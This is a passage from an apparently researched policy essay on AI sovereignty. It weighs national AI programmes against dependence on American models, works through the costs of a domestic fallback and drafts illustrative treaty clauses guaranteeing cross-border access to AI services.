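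Sandra Wachter, an Oxford professor who studies the regulation of technology, doubts that Europe needs to match this. She told Nolan that if the best American models are only a few percentage points better, closing the gap may not be worth the expense, and Europe could concentrate on smaller, more efficient models. Those would give Europe a fallback for much less money than parity would take.

### Bargaining power and a share of the gains

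Some supporters of national control want their country to have something that others need. IPPR's *Locked in*, published by a British think tank in November 2026, describes one camp in Britain that would accept dependence and negotiate the best terms it can, and another that would build technology other countries rely on. IPPR doubts that Britain could control a choke point alone, but thinks middle powers could become "indispensable" by pooling what they have. Chatham House's *What the UK government should do on AI and tech policy* (2026) similarly recommends investing with European and Commonwealth partners in open-source technology that no single ally could afford. Governments also want domestic companies and workers to earn some of the money AI brings in.

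National programmes may not deliver that money. Woodward and Rogoyski cite the Center for a New American Security's finding that about 70% of government-backed projects have a foreign partner, and four fifths of those partners are American. A country that funds a project to reduce its dependence on foreign companies can therefore end up sending much of the money to those same companies.

Pooling would help with scale, but governments find it hard to agree on who pays and who benefits. The European Commission's technology package of June 2026 aims for €422 billion of investment over ten years, but the Commission has not yet decided how to finance it. Only about 10% of cloud contracts would have to meet a strong European sovereignty standard. The economist Cristina Caffarra, who campaigns for European technology, called the package "very feeble".

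### Access to the best models

The American government argues for free operation on the grounds that countries gain most by adopting the best technology now. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, made this case in New Delhi in February 2026. In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, Kratsios (2026) said that more than three quarters of the billion people who use the leading American platforms are outside the United States, that no country could realistically supply all its own technology, and that those waiting to do so would fall behind.

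Kratsios was promoting American exports, but Song and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from the buyers' side. They argue that lacking access to the best AI systems is itself a threat to sovereignty, because a country without them will be less able to defend itself, grow its economy or run public services. Only 32 countries have data centres specialised for AI. A clinic in one of the other 160 or so can often realistically choose only between a foreign model and none.

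A permission rule would probably do the most harm in these countries. Their regulators have the fewest specialists to examine applications, so the queue would be longest there, and the alternatives there are also the worst.

But free entry does not solve every problem for poorer countries. Kratsios himself said they lack the money and technical skills to use AI well. Commercial developers also have little reason to improve their models in languages with few paying customers. Kratsios promised that American companies would build infrastructure that the buyer would own ("They build it; it's yours"), but this looked less reassuring four months later, when Washington cut off all foreign access to two models.

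### Duplicated effort

National programmes can waste money by repeating one another's work. Tanner and colleagues warn that governments may be left with expensive systems that few people use, because AI development benefits from economies of scale and international research. The equipment and models also lose value quickly. Woodward and Rogoyski cite an estimate that better methods halve the computing needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, matching a model trained today would take about 4% as much computing in three years. Restrictions on data add to the cost, and the OECD and WTO estimate that the strictest rules would cost several per cent of world GDP.

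Waiting for costs to fall works only if somebody else keeps training and publishing models. If every government waited, they would all depend on the same few developers. Some duplicated training therefore reduces that dependence and maintains competition.

The waste is also much smaller for modest projects. At the New Delhi summit, French president Emmanuel Macron praised India for developing small models that run on smartphones. IAPS's *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* quotes him as saying that Europe and India "chose independence, and both were right". Adapting an open-weight model to a national language costs a few million dollars, according to Woodward and Rogoyski, and can be worthwhile even when building a national frontier model is not.

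### Censorship

A government that decides which models may operate can also decide which outputs to forbid, as China does through its registration rules. Tanner and colleagues warn that officials can invoke sovereignty to justify surveillance, filtering and political control of digital infrastructure, especially in countries without transparent institutions. Even a government with good intentions would pass this power on to successors who might abuse it.

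Defenders of control answer that foreign companies also choose what their models refuse to discuss, and that local voters have no influence over those choices. Foreign models can also be censored, as Kimi K3 is on questions about Tiananmen. But people with access to several models can compare answers, whereas a list of approved models may leave them with only one version of events. A state can reduce this risk by judging models only on measurable dangers, such as hacking ability, and not on political speech.

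### An arms race

In *The Dangers of AI Sovereignty*, published in the legal publication Lawfare, Frazier (2025) distinguishes weak sovereignty from strong. A country with weak sovereignty lets trusted allies control part of what its AI needs, while one that wants strong sovereignty insists on domestic data, computing power, talent and energy. Frazier thinks an arms race becomes more likely if many countries pursue the strong version.

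He argues that governments that regard AI as a security asset confine its development to approved institutions, while the high cost of data centres favours companies close to the state. Military projects then attract most of the money and staff, leaving less for health care or climate research. Scientists share less across borders, other governments respond by doing the same, and each country ends up facing the hostility it was trying to protect itself against.

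Clancy and Naugle describe a similar spiral in a cause-and-effect diagram. A government that sees a rival's AI capacity growing invests more in its own and gains a reason to attack the rival's chip supplies, electricity or data centres. Their examples include Iran's drone strikes on data centres. Their model contains no measurements, so it can explain how an arms race might develop but not how likely one is.

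Critics can answer that the United States and China are already competing and would continue without other countries' programmes. A public Swiss model for translating official documents threatens nobody. Frazier's examples suggest that suppliers are partly to blame. He points to the American Diffusion Rule and to allies' doubts about American reliability, which made Canada and others hesitate to buy F-35 fighters that the United States would maintain. If he is right, a supplier that restricts exports can set off the spiral as easily as a buyer that seeks independence.

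Frazier proposes "presumptive sharing", under which a state would have to justify withholding a technology, rather than others having to justify their need for it. This applies the freedom presumption to supplier states. He admits that participants would have to give up some domestic control. For governments unwilling to do that, he suggests putting a fixed share of the military AI budget, perhaps 5%, into independent funds for health, education and other civilian uses.

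### Managed interdependence

Since almost no country can be self-sufficient in AI, Tanner and colleagues recommend "managed interdependence", which means reducing the most dangerous dependencies through alliances and multiple suppliers while accepting the rest. For each part of the supply chain, a government would ask:

- whether a disruption there would stop everything else;
- whether policy could improve the country's position within three to five years;
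- whether other suppliers exist;
- whether contracts, diversification or technical design could reduce a dependency that the country cannot end.

Suppose Portugal applied these questions. Losing its supply of chips would eventually stop most AI work, but Portugal could not build a chip industry in five years and would find few alternatives to Nvidia. It could still spread its computing among several cloud companies and keep spare machines. Models are easier to replace because several companies offer good ones, so the government could require public agencies to use software that works with more than one. Applications for Portuguese schools or courts are easier still to replace, since Portuguese companies could write them.

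In a 2024 deal between Microsoft and the Emirati company G42, for example, the Emirates gave up many decisions about security and governance in exchange for computing power they could not easily have obtained otherwise. The Emirates own the buildings and machines, while Microsoft operates the service and handles compliance.

Managed interdependence is a weak proposal because the term can describe almost any policy between isolation and complete dependence. Its success also depends on suppliers keeping to their terms, and Tanner and colleagues wrote their report four months before the June ban. Brookings, which published the report, receives donations from Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and the chipmaker TSMC, all of which would gain if governments kept buying from abroad. Brookings says that donations do not influence its findings. Woodward and Rogoyski, who are more worried about cut-offs,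 also conclude that most states cannot do without foreign technology.

### Agency, interoperability and openness

Luca Belli, who works on digital policy at FGV Law School in Rio de Janeiro, defines sovereignty as "agency under constraint" in *Operationalizing AI Sovereignty Through Agency, Interoperability, and Openness* (2026). He argues that a dependent country should protect its agency, meaning its ability to switch providers, impose conditions on them, adapt their technology and take part in making the rules.

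Interoperability means that systems from different suppliers work together, so a customer can replace one without rebuilding everything. Openness means that people can inspect, reuse and change the technology. Belli recognises that interoperability is useless if there is no other supplier to switch to, and that openness does little for a country whose engineers cannot audit or modify what they download. Large companies can also build open components into closed products and keep most of the profit.

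Belli tests a "sovereign" project by asking whether it increases a country's ability to make independent choices, reduces the country's reliance on one supplier, and preserves openness without creating new weaknesses. A national data centre that can run only one foreign company's software fails the second test, while a ministry that can move its work between three foreign models passes it, even though it owns none of them. These tests are more useful than asking where the machines are or who owns the building.

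Belli gives the state a larger role than Tanner and colleagues do. He recommends public investment in research, data and specialised computing, and wants countries to buy equipment together and share facilities, with help from development banks. He admits that such cooperation will be hard to maintain between unequal partners with different interests.

Singh and Sengupta, two Accenture researchers writing in a personal capacity, turned the choice between openness and isolation into an equation. They score a country's openness, O, from 0 (isolation) to 1 (full integration). The benefits of openness grow more slowly as O increases, following g × ln(1 + kO), where g and k set their size and shape. The cost of exposure to foreign suppliers rises in proportion, as cO, where c combines the size of the risk and how much the government minds it. If the government gives sovereignty a weight of α and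 the benefits of openness a weight of 1 − α, the best level of openness is:

O* = (1 − α)g / c − 1/k

If the result is below 0, isolation is best, and if it is above 1, complete openness is best. Singh and Sengupta conclude that the extremes are rarely right, but the equation alone does not establish this. With α = 0.5, g = 1 and k = 4, for example, complete openness is best when c is 0.4 or lower, isolation is best when c is 2 or higher, and a mixture is best only between those values. Nobody has measured c for any country.

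### Is a domestic fallback worth its cost?

A simpler calculation shows when a country should pay for a domestic model to use in an emergency. Suppose, for illustration, that a foreign model is worth 100 a year to the country after paying for it. If the supplier state cuts off access for a year and the country has no replacement, the value that year is −50, because hospitals, banks and offices have reorganised their work around the model and must undo those changes.

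A domestic fallback could be an open-weight model on machines that the government controls. Suppose it costs 15 a year to keep ready and is worth 60 in a year when the country uses it, with no disruption during the switch. If p is the chance of a cut-off in any year, the average yearly results are:

- **Foreign model only:** 100(1 − p) − 50p = 100 − 150p
- **Foreign model and fallback:** 100(1 − p) + 60p − 15 = 85 − 40p
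- **Domestic model only:** 60 − 15 = 45

| Yearly chance of a cut-off | Foreign only | Foreign and fallback | Domestic only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 85 | 45 |
| 5% | 92.5 | 83 | 45 |
| 10% | 85 | 81 | 45 |
| 20% | 70 | 77 | 45 |
| 50% | 25 | 65 | 45 |
| 100% | −50 | 45 | 45 |

In a cut-off year the fallback saves 110, the difference between 60 and −50. It is worth having when 110p is more than 15, which means a yearly cut-off chance p above about 14%, or roughly one cut-off every seven years. Using only the domestic model beats using only the foreign one when p exceeds about 37%, but it never does better than having both, because a country with both can use the stronger model whenever it is available.

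Nobody can estimate well the chance that the United States would cut off an ally's access to AI for a year, because it has never done so. The chance is presumably higher for a country that might face American sanctions than for Britain. The cost of domestic machines is easier to estimate. Woodward and Rogoyski put it at tens of millions to the low hundreds of millions of dollars for government and critical services, far less than the cost of training a frontier model.

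### What would change the answer

The result depends heavily on how long a cut-off lasts. The June ban lasted 19 days. If harm grows in proportion to time, the fallback would save about 6 during a ban of that length, less than its yearly cost of 15. The country would need about 50 days of interruption a year to break even. But harm may not grow so evenly. A hospital could suffer most on the first day, while a business might manage for a few weeks and then start losing customers.

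A country may not need a domestic fallback if it can quickly switch to another foreign supplier. It would never use a domestic model worth 60 a year if it could switch to a foreign one worth 90. But the second supplier would have to be beyond the reach of the same cutoff order, since Washington could cut off two American models at once.

The domestic fallback model could also fail when the country needs it. If half of all cut-offs disabled it too, the chance of a cut-off needed to justify the fallback would double to about 27%.

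Even the supply of open-weight models depends on politics. In July 2026, after reports that Washington might restrict access to Chinese open models, a trade group wrote to the government on behalf of 179 founders and companies, asking it not to restrict publication itself. Two days later Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta and others published a joint statement defending open models. OpenAI and Anthropic were lobbying on the other side. Woodward and Rogoyski advise governments to store lawfully obtained weights and keep the means to run them, rather than rely on downloading them later.

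A country might need to use its domestic model every day to keep it good. Suppose an unused fallback would be worth only 30 in an emergency, while a model in daily use would still be worth 60. The fallback would then be worth keeping only if the chance of a cut-off were above 19%, and using the domestic model alone would be best above about 57%. This is the strongest economic reason to favour a domestic supplier before a crisis, but it applies only when the risk of losing the foreign one is very high.

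Using a foreign model may also do harm in ordinary years, which the figure of 100 does not count. If that harm exceeds 55 a year, using only the domestic model is best regardless of the chance of a cut-off. Harm that large is unlikely for a bank summarising loan files, but quite possible for an army whose questions would reveal its plans.

Averages also don't show how bad the worst year would be. At a 10% chance of a cut-off, keeping the fallback lowers the average result from 85 to 81 but raises the result in a cut-off year from −50 to 45. A government might accept the lower average for the same reason that households buy fire insurance.

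The fallback could help even if no cut-off ever happens. It would reduce the country's loss from a cut-off, compared with a normal year, from 150 to 40. A supplier state that threatened to withdraw its models would therefore have much less leverage, and the country could refuse demands it would otherwise have to accept.

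## What would negotiated rights for cross-border AI look like?

A domestic fallback limits the damage from a cut-off, while an agreement between states might make cut-offs rarer, or at least slower, as air services agreements do for flights. Governments have no such agreement for AI, but some have signed trade clauses on data, computers and software that cover part of what one would need.

### The trade clauses that already exist

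The CPTPP, a Pacific trade agreement whose members include Japan, Vietnam and Britain, has three relevant clauses. Members must let businesses send information, including personal data, across their borders. They may not require a company to use local computing facilities in order to do business. They also may not demand the source code of mass-market software before letting a company from another member country sell it. If a Canadian company served Japanese users from Montreal, Japan could not normally insist on a data centre in Osaka.

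The exceptions are wide. A member may depart from the two data clauses for a "legitimate public policy objective" if the measure is no stricter than necessary and does not disguise protectionism. The clauses also do not cover government data or financial institutions, so they would not stop a member from requiring its banks to keep their systems in the country, as Indonesia does.

The USMCA, between the United States, Mexico and Canada, goes further. Its ban on localisation has no public-policy exception. The ban also covers banks, as long as financial regulators have immediate, direct, complete and ongoing access to the records they need. The USMCA protects algorithms as well as source code, but a regulator or court may demand either for a specific investigation.

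None of these clauses mentions model weights. A developer could argue that weights are part of its software, and a government could answer that they are numbers produced by training, not written code. Kushe and Mugdha (2025), in *Why Free Trade Agreements are the Best Bet*, want future agreements to state that a government barred from demanding source code may still request a system's audit records and information about its security.

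Singapore has signed several digital economy agreements, which cover similar topics in more detail. Its 2020 agreement with Australia was the first to give AI its own article, according to Kushe and Mugdha, but such articles mostly commit governments to cooperate without specifying how. The two lawyers cite a World Trade Organization (WTO) finding that only 2% of regional trade and digital economy agreements had any explicit AI provision by October 2025.

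The security exceptions would matter most if a government cut off access. Both the CPTPP and the USMCA let a government take any measure that "it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests. When Canadians lost access to Fable in June 2026, Canada could have argued that Washington was blocking trade in data or services. Washington would have relied on the exception, which leaves arbitrators very little to examine.

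The WTO's older exception is narrower, because it covers only listed circumstances such as war or another "emergency in international relations". Russia used it to defend stopping Ukrainian goods from crossing its territory to Kazakhstan. In 2019 a WTO panel held that judges could check whether an emergency existed, and found that one did. The United States does not accept such review, and refused to remove its steel tariffs when panels ruled against them in 2022.

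A WTO agreement on electronic commerce would add little. About 80 members agreed on most of a text in July 2024, covering matters such as electronic signatures and customs duties on digital transmissions. The text has no clauses on free data flows, localisation or source code, because the United States withdrew its support for them in October 2023. Adding the agreement to the WTO's rules requires every member's consent, so a single member can block it, and Kushe and Mugdha described the effort as stalled in December 2025.

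### The American exports programme

The United States has preferred to sell AI abroad through packages that it approves. Under a July 2025 executive order, groups of companies can offer foreign buyers a complete set of chips, data services, models, security and applications. *What the American AI Exports Program Means for Europe* (2026), from the Berlin think tank GPPi, describes the conditions. In principle, at least 51% of the hardware's value must be American, and the models must come from American-owned and American-controlled companies. No group may include a Chinese company or a Chinese open-weight model.

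A non-American company can be the main supplier of hardware or models only in exceptional cases, and only in its home country. GPPi gives the example of the French developer Mistral, which could supply the model in a package for France if American companies provided the other layers, but could not do so for Morocco. This restriction works much like the ownership rule in airline treaties.

The Commerce Department received 78 applications, fewer than its former officials had expected. It renamed the scheme the American SI Exports Program, with "SI" standing for "Super Intelligence", and announced the first 33 groups on 16 November 2026. *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (Stan, 2026) reports that American diplomats will offer the packages from a "menu". Companies whose packages are chosen get help with foreign governments, faster export reviews and priority referrals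 for federal finance. A second phase, for companies bidding on single deals, opened on 30 November.

These benefits go to the sellers. A foreign ministry that buys a package gets good equipment, perhaps on good terms, but none of the listed benefits assures it that Washington will leave the service running. CNAS's *American AI Exports Need a Sovereignty Solution* (April 2026) warned that buyers already feared American "kill switches" and that assurances would not be enough. It recommended offering technology that hides a customer's data from the cloud provider, American open-weight models that buyers can run themselves, and a larger role for local companies. Open-weight models would prevent a cut-off, but hiding the data would not.

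Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026) make a different criticism in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, that the government may simply approve deals the industry would have made anyway. Washington also continues to negotiate with individual governments outside the programme. In November the U.S. Department of Commerce announced an agreement that allows the export of tens of billions of dollars' worth of advanced chips to Qatar (*Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar*, 2026).

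### The G7's "trusted partners"

G7 leaders met at Evian in France from 15 to 17 June 2026, days after the ban on foreign use of Fable and Mythos. Reuters' *G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access for cutting-edge US AI models* (2026) reported that, on the sidelines of the opening dinner, delegates had discussed with Lutnick a scheme that would have exempted a limited number of "trusted partners" from the ban. One diplomat said the partners could be countries or companies.

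Access would depend heavily on whether the partners were countries or companies. If Britain were the partner, any British hospital might qualify, and the British government could complain if Washington broke its word. If the partners were companies, a bank in London might keep its access while the hospital next door lost it. Al Majalla's *The G7 grapples with the politics of AI access* also argues that the scheme would rank Western countries by how far Washington trusts them.

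At a lunch with the leaders, the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind proposed an American-led alliance to set AI rules. Canada supported the idea, but nothing binding came of it (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition*). The leaders did agree on the "sharing of data, impartial evaluations and common standards" for assessing AI models (Bitter, 2026, *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7*).

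Two weeks later Washington lifted the ban, which removed the main reason for the scheme. On 1 July the European Commission was still asking Anthropic for access to Mythos. The phrase "trusted partners" still appears in an American scheme with a different purpose. President Trump's order of 2 June, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), lets the government and developers choose partners to get early access to powerful models, mainly to protect critical infrastructure. It does not mention allied governments. In October the Federation of American Scientists found in *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) that officials had still not published criteria for choosing these partners.

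### An illustrative ladder of AI rights

Governments could negotiate more precisely if they separated the things a foreign AI company might want to do, as they did for airlines. The ladder below illustrates this with five rights that states could grant separately. No government has proposed it.

| Right | Example | Who must agree | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transit | A query from Mumbai to Paris crosses Egypt by cable | The state that the data crosses | No reading or delaying the traffic; reasonable fees |
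| Hosting without local service | A data centre in Johor serves only customers in Japan | The host state, and the supplier state for chips and weights | Host inspects the site but not the customers' data |
| Remote service | A clinic in Nairobi uses a model in Virginia | The user state and the supplier state | Local contact; local law; notice before a cut-off |
| Service from a local data centre | An American model runs in Frankfurt for German customers | The user state, which is also the host, and the supplier state | Protection of the weights; local inspection |
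| Service to third countries | An American model in Johor serves Thai hospitals | The host, user and supplier states | Checks on customers; no resale to barred users |

Most governments would give up little by letting AI traffic pass through their territory, as they already let aircraft fly over. The constitution of the International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency, lets a state suspend international communications if it notifies the other members immediately. Parties to an AI agreement could limit their use of that power against each other. Most cables between Europe and Asia cross Egypt, which would have to decide whether it gained more from charging for the route or from a promise that others would not block its own traffic.

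Hosting resembles a refuelling stop, except that a data centre stays for years and uses a lot of electricity, so the host would want taxes, jobs or a share of the computing power in return. Customers would want the host to promise that its police would not seize their data. Estonia has such a promise from Luxembourg, and the draft Saudi law would offer one to private companies.

For remote AI services, the user country's permission is usually easy to get, but the supplier country's promise not to withdraw the service is harder to secure. In an airline treaty, both governments promise to admit each other's aircraft. In an AI agreement between Kenya and the United States, for example, Kenya would promise to admit the model, while the United States would promise to let the service continue.

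A local data centre gives the user state a facility it can inspect, but it also puts a copy of the weights outside the supplier state. The supplier state might reasonably insist on guarded buildings, vetted staff and chips that keep the weights encrypted. China's draft export controls already treat the right to local hosting separately from remote service.

Service to third countries would be the hardest to negotiate, just as the fifth freedom was for airlines. The United States already restricts some of this service through the November chip rule. The rule's text, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), also lets the commerce secretary add countries to the five that face extra controls. An agreement could replace that discretion with a fixed list of barred customers, so that a host such as Malaysia would know in advance which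 contracts were safe to sign.

### Five draft clauses

An agreement granting remote service would need rules about when a government may stop it. The following wording is also an illustration:

1. **Notice.** A supplier state shall give 90 days' written notice, with reasons, before it orders a provider to suspend service in the other state. In an emergency it may suspend service at once for up to 14 days, and shall give its reasons within 72 hours.
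2. **Continuity.** For twelve months after any suspension, the provider may go on serving the hospitals, utilities and emergency services on a list that both states have agreed, using the suspended model or the best one still available.
3. **Grounds for refusal.** A state may refuse or suspend service only if the model fails an agreed safety test, if there is evidence of serious misuse or of theft of weights or chips, or if the provider breaks a published law that applies equally to domestic companies.
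4. **Disputes.** Three arbitrators shall rule within 30 days. If a state does not comply with the ruling, the other may withdraw rights of similar value.
5. **Shared testing.** Each state shall let developers give the other's testers access to a new model on the same day as its own.

The notice clause would have changed the June ban less than its supporters might hope. Washington could still have suspended Fable on 12 June, but it would have had to give its allies reasons by 15 June and restore the service by 26 June, five days before Fable came back. The reasons would have been the larger gain, because Lutnick's letter contained none. The 90-day period is the same length as the grace period in the November chip rule.

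Washington already accepts the idea behind the continuity clause, at least for Americans. The order of 2 June directs officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get advanced models for cyber defence. Two weeks after the June ban, the Commerce Department exempted a list of more than 100 institutions. If two governments agreed on such a list beforehand, they would have time to check the accounts on it, which could make it harder for criminals to pose as a hospital.

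A stronger version of the continuity clause would put a sealed copy of the model in the user state, to be opened if service stopped. This would protect the hospital even if the supplier state ignored the agreement, but a leading developer would probably refuse because an extra copy would make the model easier to steal. Continued access to an older model is a more realistic demand, and Anthropic kept its older models running in June without a treaty.

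Governments would argue most about the grounds for refusal. If the refusal clause had a security exception like the CPTPP's, the other four clauses would bind no state in a crisis, but the United States would not sign without one. A compromise would let a state invoke security but require it, for example, to refund customers or lose rights of its own for the same period. The clause should also require a state that suspends a model abroad because of faulty safeguards to suspend it at home, since domestic criminals can bypass them in the same way.

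Safety tests would be a fair ground for cutting off a service only if both sides knew what the tests were. Trump's order classifies the American tests of models' hacking ability. The Federation of American Scientists objects that the director of the National Security Agency both helps set the standard and decides which models meet it. It proposes that federally funded research centres check the tests and that the government publish the criteria for trusted partners. An ally would need at least these safeguards before it accepted an American test result as a reason to lose a service.

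Airline disputes are a useful model for the fourth clause. In May 1978 French police stopped passengers from leaving a Pan Am aircraft in Paris because the airline had switched to a smaller plane in London. The United States prepared to bar some Air France flights to Los Angeles. The two governments went to arbitration in July and had a decision by December. The arbitrators found that Pan Am could change planes and that the American threat had been a proportionate response. By contrast, it took three years to settle the arguments over jurisdiction in Qatar's complaint about closed airspace.

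Retaliation works for a country that buys or sells a lot. Kenya could not hurt the United States by withdrawing rights of similar value, so smaller states would want a clause that lets other members retaliate alongside them.

The shared testing clause is the closest to current practice. British and American testers examined Kimi K3 together in July, and in October Washington reportedly dropped its objection to early British tests of American models. Trump's new AI task force said on 9 October that developers must report security incidents involving their models, according to the Straits Times. Under an agreement, both governments could receive those reports, and a later US administration could not make British testers wait again without breaking a written promise.

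### How would anyone detect a breach?

Customers would notice a full suspension within minutes, but they might not notice if a provider quietly gave foreigners a weaker model. Testers could check by sending the same tasks on the same day from ordinary accounts in both countries. If the model solved 80% of the tasks at home and 70% abroad, they would need about 290 tasks from each country for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If the gap were only two percentage points, they would need about 6,500 from each country. The testers would have to hide their identity, because a provider that recognised their accounts could give them the better model.

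Secret demands for data are much harder to detect. American courts can forbid a provider to tell a customer that it has handed over records. An agreement could require each government to publish how many such demands it makes each year, but the other side would have to trust the figure. Where the technology allows, customers with very sensitive data would do better to encrypt it so that the provider cannot read it.

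If rights depend on where chips are, inspectors can check a chip's location by timing its replies to a computer in a known place. A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, would need at least about 26 milliseconds to answer a computer there. A reply within two milliseconds proves that the chip is no more than 200 kilometres away, since an operator can delay a reply but not speed it up. The test could show that a chip had not gone to China, but it could not reliably tell Singapore from Johor, which is just across a narrow strait. To find out who is renting the chip, inspectors would need the data centre's customer records.

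### Why would a supplier state sign?

French President Macron gave the commercial reason at Evian when he said that nobody would buy American AI if they feared it could be shut off at any moment (Stargardter, 2026, *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access*). He overstated the risk, since foreigners kept buying American AI after June. But a buyer who fears a cut-off will pay less or spend money on a substitute.

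In the earlier illustrative calculation, cutting the yearly chance of a cut-off from 20% to 5% would be worth 22.5 a year to a country that relied only on a foreign model, and the supplier's companies could charge for some of that. At 5% the country would have no financial reason to keep a domestic fallback, but without one it would lose much more if the supplier broke its promise.

In return, the user state might also drop its localisation rules, apply the supplier state's export controls or accept its safety tests. Omran Sharaf, an assistant foreign minister of the United Arab Emirates, told Axios that he wanted partners to apply similar standards to these technologies instead of having something "imposed". Governments would refuse some other trades. A European Commission spokesperson said the same week that the EU's legislation was not up for negotiation.

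However, the power to cut off a customer is useful only while the supplier is free to use it. GPPi expects any American administration to use access as both a reward and a threat as long as American developers stay ahead. On this view, Washington would sign an agreement when its lead shrank, when buyers would need the promise least. The present administration has shown little interest in giving up its discretion.

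Competition could change that, as it did when the Dutch open skies agreement pressured Germany to sign one. If China promised continued service to Brazil or Indonesia, American companies would have a strong reason to ask Washington for a matching promise. The obvious first partners for the United States would be countries that supply something it needs, such as the Netherlands, which makes chipmaking machines.

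American presidents usually make air services agreements without asking the Senate to ratify them, and they could make AI agreements the same way. That makes signing easier, but the next president could withdraw just as easily, after giving whatever notice the agreement required.

### Certifying jurisdictions

Bilateral agreements would leave gaps between countries with different partners. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager et al., 2023) proposes a worldwide system instead. An international AI organisation would set minimum standards and check whether each country's regulator enforced them. It would certify countries rather than inspect every company or model. Members would ban imports of goods with AI from uncertified countries anywhere in their supply chain, and could also refuse to sell AI chips to those countries. The plan excludes military AI.

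The proposal borrows from aviation, shipping and the rules against money laundering. The American aviation regulator already assesses a foreign country's safety oversight rather than each of its airlines. When it downgraded Mexico's rating in May 2021, Mexican airlines could keep their existing flights to the United States but could not add new ones. Mexico changed its laws, trained more inspectors and regained the top rating in September 2023.

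Mexico had a strong reason to comply, because its airlines earned much of their money on American routes. A certification system for AI would need a similar penalty, and the import ban is the weakest part of the design. The United States set a precedent by banning shrimp from countries whose fleets did not protect sea turtles. The WTO's judges objected in 1998 to how it applied the ban, but accepted a more flexible version in 2001. An inspector can check a shrimp boat's nets, but nobody can tell by examining a German car whether an engineer used an uncertified model to design its door handle.

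Refusing to sell chips would be easier to enforce, but only the few countries that make them could do it. The organisation would also find it hard to refuse certification to the United States or China, since most members depend on one or both. Certification would probably work best on countries in the middle, such as those that host data centres for foreign companies. Once certified, Malaysia might get the right to serve third countries without having to satisfy the commerce secretary each time.

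Certification also does not protect a country that fears losing access to foreign AI. It gives importers grounds to refuse foreign AI, but the design does not require a certified supplier state to keep serving a certified customer. Members could add that requirement.

### Three layers

Stauffacher, whose paper the ICT4Peace Foundation in Geneva published in July 2026, would put much less of AI under international rules. A binding agreement would cover only the extreme risks of people losing control of the most advanced systems or someone using them for biological, cyber or military harm. Cooperation on testing methods, incident reports and mutual recognition of assessments would be voluntary. Everything else, including content rules, data localisation and industrial policy, would remain a national choice.

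The binding rules would apply to a model that took at least 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ operations to train and showed abilities well beyond the previous best. Switzerland's Apertus, which took about 6 × 10²⁴, would fall far below that threshold. Stauffacher thinks rivals such as the United States and China could both accept this test because it depends on what a system can do, not on who built it.

A model that is well beyond its predecessors this year will be ordinary next year, but just as good at breaking into a hospital's computers. Under the second half of the test, a developer could then publish the weights of an equally capable model without falling under the binding rules. Better training methods weaken the first half too. If they keep improving at their recent rate, a developer could match a 10²⁶ model in three years with less computing than Apertus used. Stauffacher proposes that a United Nations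 scientific panel regularly review the threshold, but the panel would have to replace it with tests of dangerous abilities, not just adjust the number.

The banking precedent comes from the rules for "global systemically important banks". Since 2011 regulators have used measures such as size, complexity and links to other banks to identify about 30 banks whose failure could damage the world economy. These banks must hold more capital and plan for their own collapse, while governments regulate other banks as they like. The rules are a good model for keeping an agreement's scope narrow but a poor one for a binding treaty, because the international standards have no legal force until each country puts them into its own law. They also proved less reliable in a crisis than they had seemed. When Credit Suisse was failing in March 2023, the Swiss government set aside the plan for winding it up and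 arranged a sale to its rival UBS.

Stauffacher models the second half of the bargain, access, on the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. Countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them, and in return the treaty recognised their right to peaceful nuclear technology and called for the fullest possible exchange of it. He argues that most states will reject binding AI rules unless they also get access, and he warns that many poorer countries think the nuclear powers never kept their part of the 1968 agreement.

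The access he has in mind is help adapting open-weight models, shared regional computing centres and public funding for open models like Apertus. These would be worth more to Kenya than a legal right to Fable that it could not afford to use. They would not have helped the British hospitals that lost Fable in June, because the three layers contain no promise about closed models. A government worried about cut-offs would still need a separate agreement with the supplier state.

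The nuclear treaty also shows that a large country can get much of the benefit of such a bargain without joining it. India never joined the treaty, and it tested nuclear weapons in 1974 and 1998. In 2008 the main nuclear exporters, at Washington's urging, agreed to sell it civilian technology anyway. This gave India much the same access as countries that had for decades kept their promise not to acquire nuclear weapons.
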